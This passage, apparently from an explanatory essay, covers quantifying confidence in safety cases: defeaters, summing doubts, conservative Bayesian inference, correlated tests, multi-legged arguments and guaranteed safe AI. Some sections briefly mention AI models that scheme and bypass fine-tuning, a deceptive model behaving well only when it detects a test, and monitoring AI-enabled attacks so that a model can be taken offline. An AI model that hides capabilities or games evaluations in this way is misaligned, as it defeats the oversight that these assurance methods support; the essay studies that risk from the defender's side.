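*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build these cases, in which every step should be deductive. If the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. An observed rate of 2% in 10,000 test episodes does not imply a rate below 5% in use. To make this step deductive, the team has to add side-claims, for example that the episodes were independent, that they resemble real deliveries and that the script counted them correctly. Each side-claim needs its own evidence.

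The team also searches for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. It can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For example, the evidence might be that a system passed N tests. But almost any system, even an unreliable one, will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim therefore has to be that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures.

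People who build a safety case want it to succeed, which makes them poor at finding its flaws. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends having challengers look for them, including some from outside the company. It mentions an external review of a missile defense system in which reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. Searches like this are the most direct way to lower a, because a team can fix only the flaws that someone has found.

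### Adding up the doubts

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives two ways to combine the doubts that remain. If the top claim needs all the lower claims to be true, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about them. This "sum of doubts" is the union bound again, so it does not require independence. If the lower claims are independent, one can instead multiply the confidence in each.

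For the delivery robot, the list might look like this:

| What could be wrong | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The sample was unlucky (δ) | 0.000001 |
| The test script is faulty | 0.01 |
| The test deliveries do not resemble real ones | 0.02 |
| Sum of doubts | 0.030001 |

Multiplying the confidences gives a doubt of 2.98%, nearly the same as the sum of 3.0001%. Eliminating δ would lower the sum to 3%, while halving the doubt about the test deliveries would lower it to about 2%.

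The 3% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the certificate is false. A robot can be safe even if the script that tested it was faulty. To get the risk of a false certificate, one has to multiply each doubt by its own h. For the copied deliveries, h was at most 0.118. If unrepresentative deliveries made the certificate false a quarter of the time, the total would be

10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.118 + 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0062

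which is about a fifth of the sum of doubts. Adding the doubts without this step amounts to setting every h to 1.

### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to part of a published template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They chose the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim has three parts: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, the developer updates its safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline one day after that. Each part needs evidence and a side-claim, and another side-claim ties the three together, which makes seven probabilities to estimate.

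Barrett and colleagues illustrate the two methods by setting the seven probabilities to hypothetical values between 60% and 90%. The doubts then add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero, while multiplying gives 17%. The reverse calculation is more informative because it doesn't depend on these hypothetical values. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever method it used. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case.

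They also wanted a repeatable way to estimate doubts, so they asked 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold, and gave the copies a summary of the answers between rounds. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven defeaters, including the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but copies of one model have the same training and probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The method did produce better-calibrated forecasts than the forecasting site Metaculus, though only on a selected set of questions.

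Under both ways of combining doubts, a more thorough case can score lower, because every added claim brings some doubt and reduces the total confidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim rests on four others, each held with 99% confidence, which gives 96%. If each of those four rests on four more claims, and so on, with 99% confidence in each claim at the lowest level, confidence in the top claim falls to 85%, then 52%, then 7%. They reply that a longer argument usually takes smaller steps, which are easier to check, so the confidence in each step should be higher. For the most critical aircraft software, for instance, developers check the code against detailed requirements and those against general ones, instead of checking the code directly against the general requirements.

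This reply is reasonable, but a shorter case may also score higher simply because it leaves out doubts. If the robot team deleted the line about unrepresentative deliveries, its confidence would rise from 97% to 99% with no change to the robot or the test. Two cases' scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same doubts.

Large cases make the problem worse. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, report that six published cases had an average of 370 elements, including 110 items of evidence. With a 1% doubt about each of 110 items, the doubts would add up to 110%, and multiplying the confidences would leave 33%. Diemert and Weber estimate that assigning the numbers for a case of about this size takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, assuming an average of five minutes per judgment about an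 item of evidence. Five minutes may be enough to write down a number, but it is unlikely to be enough to discover that a script has replayed the same 100 deliveries.

### The probability of perfection

For some critical systems, engineers estimate the chance that the system has no dangerous fault at all, which they call its probability of perfection, p. Bloomfield and Rushby show how this relates to the failure rate:

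chance of failure per use = (1 − p) × (chance that a faulty system fails on that use)

Here 1 − p corresponds to a, and the second factor corresponds to h. Early nuclear regulators in effect set p to zero and required tests to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If they had accepted a p of 0.9, tests showing a rate below one in 100 would have been enough. Aviation rules in effect assume that a faulty system always fails, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 99.9999999% confidence that there is no fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

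They suggest asking instead whether an aircraft type will survive its whole working life without a critical failure. An aircraft type with no fault will survive any number of flights, so the chance of survival is at least p, the probability that it has no fault, however long it flies. Flights without a failure can raise that chance further. Calculating by how much normally requires a probability distribution for how bad a faulty system might be, which is hard to justify.

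Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), avoids this problem. The assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as p = 0.9, and then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Suppose an aircraft type has made r test flights without a critical failure, and a faulty type would fail with probability q per flight. The chance of surviving m more flights is

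[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The worst q lies between the extremes, because a type with a high q would probably have failed during testing and one with a very low q will probably not fail soon. After 1,000 clean test flights with p = 0.9, the worst q for the next 1,000 flights is about 1 in 1,400. Even then, the chance of any failure in those flights is at most 2.6%. Over the next 9,000 flights instead, the limit is 7.1%, and it never exceeds 10%, however many flights follow.

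The result depends mainly on the ratio of past to future flights, so a small fleet can build up the record that justifies a larger one. But the 10% doubt is large for a regulator who certifies many aircraft types, because about one in ten types would have a fault. The result is also conservative only about the beliefs left unspecified, so it is too optimistic if p is really below 0.9. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the worst-case distribution depends on the claim being assessed. An assumption that is pessimistic about surviving the next 1,000 flights may not be pessimistic about another measure of reliability.

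### Including doubt about independence

The calculation for the aircraft also assumes that test flights are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about that assumption in the calculation. The two unknowns in its model are x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If tests are independent, λ equals x. If λ is higher than x, failures tend to cluster.

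When failures cluster, a run of tests without failures can be much less informative. A system that fails 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, the chance rises to 56%, because failures come in long runs with long gaps between them. Salako and Zhao have the assessor state how likely dependence is, then find the lowest confidence consistent with that belief. They conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

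*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases where the assumption makes almost no difference and others where the difference is too large to ignore. It also finds that test results with no failures can justify less confidence in a system than results with some. This is probably because a few scattered failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas if there are none, the first cluster may simply not have occurred yet.

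This approach moves part of *a* into the calculation, where data can reduce it. It helps only with doubts that someone has thought of and can model. For example, knowing how failures cluster in summer would not help a team predict the robot's failure rate in winter.

### A second argument

A team can also support the same claim with a second argument. If the first fails with probability a, the second with probability a′, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability a·a′. As with the three LHC arguments, the gain depends on what the arguments share. If each argument fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from a common source, both fail about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if they were independent.

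*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this for a safety system that should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One argument, or leg, is a formal verification that the system meets its written specification, and the other is 4,602 tests without a failure. Verification can mislead if the specification is wrong, and testing can mislead if the oracle, the procedure that judges the test results, is wrong. The two errors may be related, since a team that misunderstands what the system should do could get both wrong.

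In Littlewood and Wright's most favorable numerical example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045. That example is more favorable than its description suggests. They give the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle as +0.075, but the doubts they report follow only if it is −0.075. With a negative covariance, the specification and the oracle are both wrong less often than they would be if their errors were independent. The table shows what their formula gives for other degrees of overlap, with a 35% chance of a wrong specification and a 50% chance of a wrong oracle throughout.

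| Chance that both are wrong | Doubt with verification only | Doubt with testing only | Doubt with both | Product of the two doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (their example) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 17.5% (independent) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| 25% (covariance of +0.075) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 | 0.015 |

If the two legs' errors have a positive covariance, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Even when the errors are independent, the combined doubt is more than four times the product of the two legs' doubts. Both legs concern the same system, and each leg's doubt already includes h, the chance that the system really is unsafe, so multiplying the doubts counts that chance twice. If the arguments are independent, one can replace a with a·a′ but cannot also square h.

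Adding a second leg to an argument can even lower confidence. In one example, testing alone gives 99.96% confidence, and a successful verification reduces it to 96.7%. The model assumes that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. The test oracle is then more likely to be wrong too, which weakens the evidence from the tests. Littlewood and Wright chose extreme numbers to get this result and do not say whether real experts hold such beliefs. Still, the example is a good reason to ask what else could explain a success before counting it as support.

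For the delivery robot, a good second argument might use complaints from real customers, collected by people who had no part in the test. That argument would not depend on the test script or the choice of test deliveries. Rerunning the same script with new random numbers would share nearly every assumption with the first run. Having different people write the two arguments also helps, but two teams with the same training may make the same mistake.

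### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

The debate over guaranteed safe AI is largely about whether these doubts make a guarantee pointless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed the approach, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a proof that others can audit.

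Defenders regard this condition as an advantage because a written world model makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can point to an equation that seems wrong. An informal assurance that a system did well in tests gives them much less to attack. Defenders also argue that a conditional bound is better than none. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests cover only the inputs someone has tried, while an attacker may find others and a deceptive model may behave well only when it detects a test. A proof can cover every input the world model allows.

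Critics reply that building the world model raises the whole problem again. Engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the physical landing. By one estimate, programming and software failures make up only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

For DNA synthesis machines, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Critics answer that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a model of the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and the body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe a related difficulty, the "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what they have managed to specify. They expect such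 gaps wherever a system works in an environment that nobody can describe completely.

The critics are right about broad claims such as "this AI will not harm anyone". No one knows how to write a world model for that, and a proof based on a poor one would leave *a* close to 1. Their argument is weaker against narrow claims. For example, proving that a DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list does not require a simulation of the body. The guarantee covers less, and the remaining doubt is about the list and the machine's hardware, which experts can examine. AI systems now write many computer-checked proofs, so the proof is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, and more of the remaining difficulty is in the world model.

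A bound that depends on assumptions is better than no bound only if people remember those assumptions. If a company reads "one in a million" on a certificate and therefore cancels its customer complaint line, the guarantee may make the robot more dangerous.

### Evidence that a dangerous system could also produce

Few safety claims about the most capable AI models include a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose a developer reports that its model poses little risk because it found nothing alarming in testing. An outside reviewer might agree that the risk is low, but only because the model cannot yet do serious harm, and might doubt that the tests would reveal a higher risk.

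METR could agree with the conclusion and still criticize the argument, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring the strength of evidence e for a claim c by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A value near 1 means strong support, and a value near 0 means almost none. Suppose, hypothetically, that a clean report is 95% likely if the risk is low and 80% likely if it is high. The measure is only 0.09, and someone who was 90% sure that the risk was low should become about 91% sure after reading the report. Doubts about whether a method would detect a higher risk are doubts about P(e | not c), which is the 80% in this example. The argument from limited capabilities does not depend on that method, but it will weaken as models improve.

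*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a Google DeepMind argument that an AI system lacks certain abilities. In a follow-up analysis, Barrett and others found that results on simplified tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, such as the claim that the system could not act as stealthily as the best humans.

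### The objection that the numbers are invented

The stated δ follows from a theorem, but someone has to guess a. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that different assessors can give very different figures. They prefer to use such numbers for less critical systems and for comparing residual doubts, and they judge critical systems mainly by whether the argument is sound. Their earlier paper cites Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the inputs in the original authors' examples. A team that wants approval can also pick a convenient number, and writing it next to a proven δ may give it more authority than it deserves.

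The usual reply is that leaving out *a* amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a guess, and a worse one than most. Judging only whether the argument is sound does not avoid the problem, because that judgment could also be wrong. Rough figures can also be enough for some decisions. If the robot team's 3% were off by up to a factor of ten, the true figure would be between 0.3% and 30%. Even at 0.3%, doubt about the assumptions would be 3,000 times δ.

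The precise value matters when a team has to decide whether a system is safe enough. A record of past errors in similar work, like the one Shlyakhter used to widen error ranges, is a better starting point than intuition. If there is no such record, the team can work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it will tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of a false certificate and thinks h is about 0.25. Then a can be at most 0.04%, and the team has to decide whether it would defend a figure that low to an outside reviewer. If it would not, reducing δ will not help, but the team can look for a second argument or accept a weaker claim.
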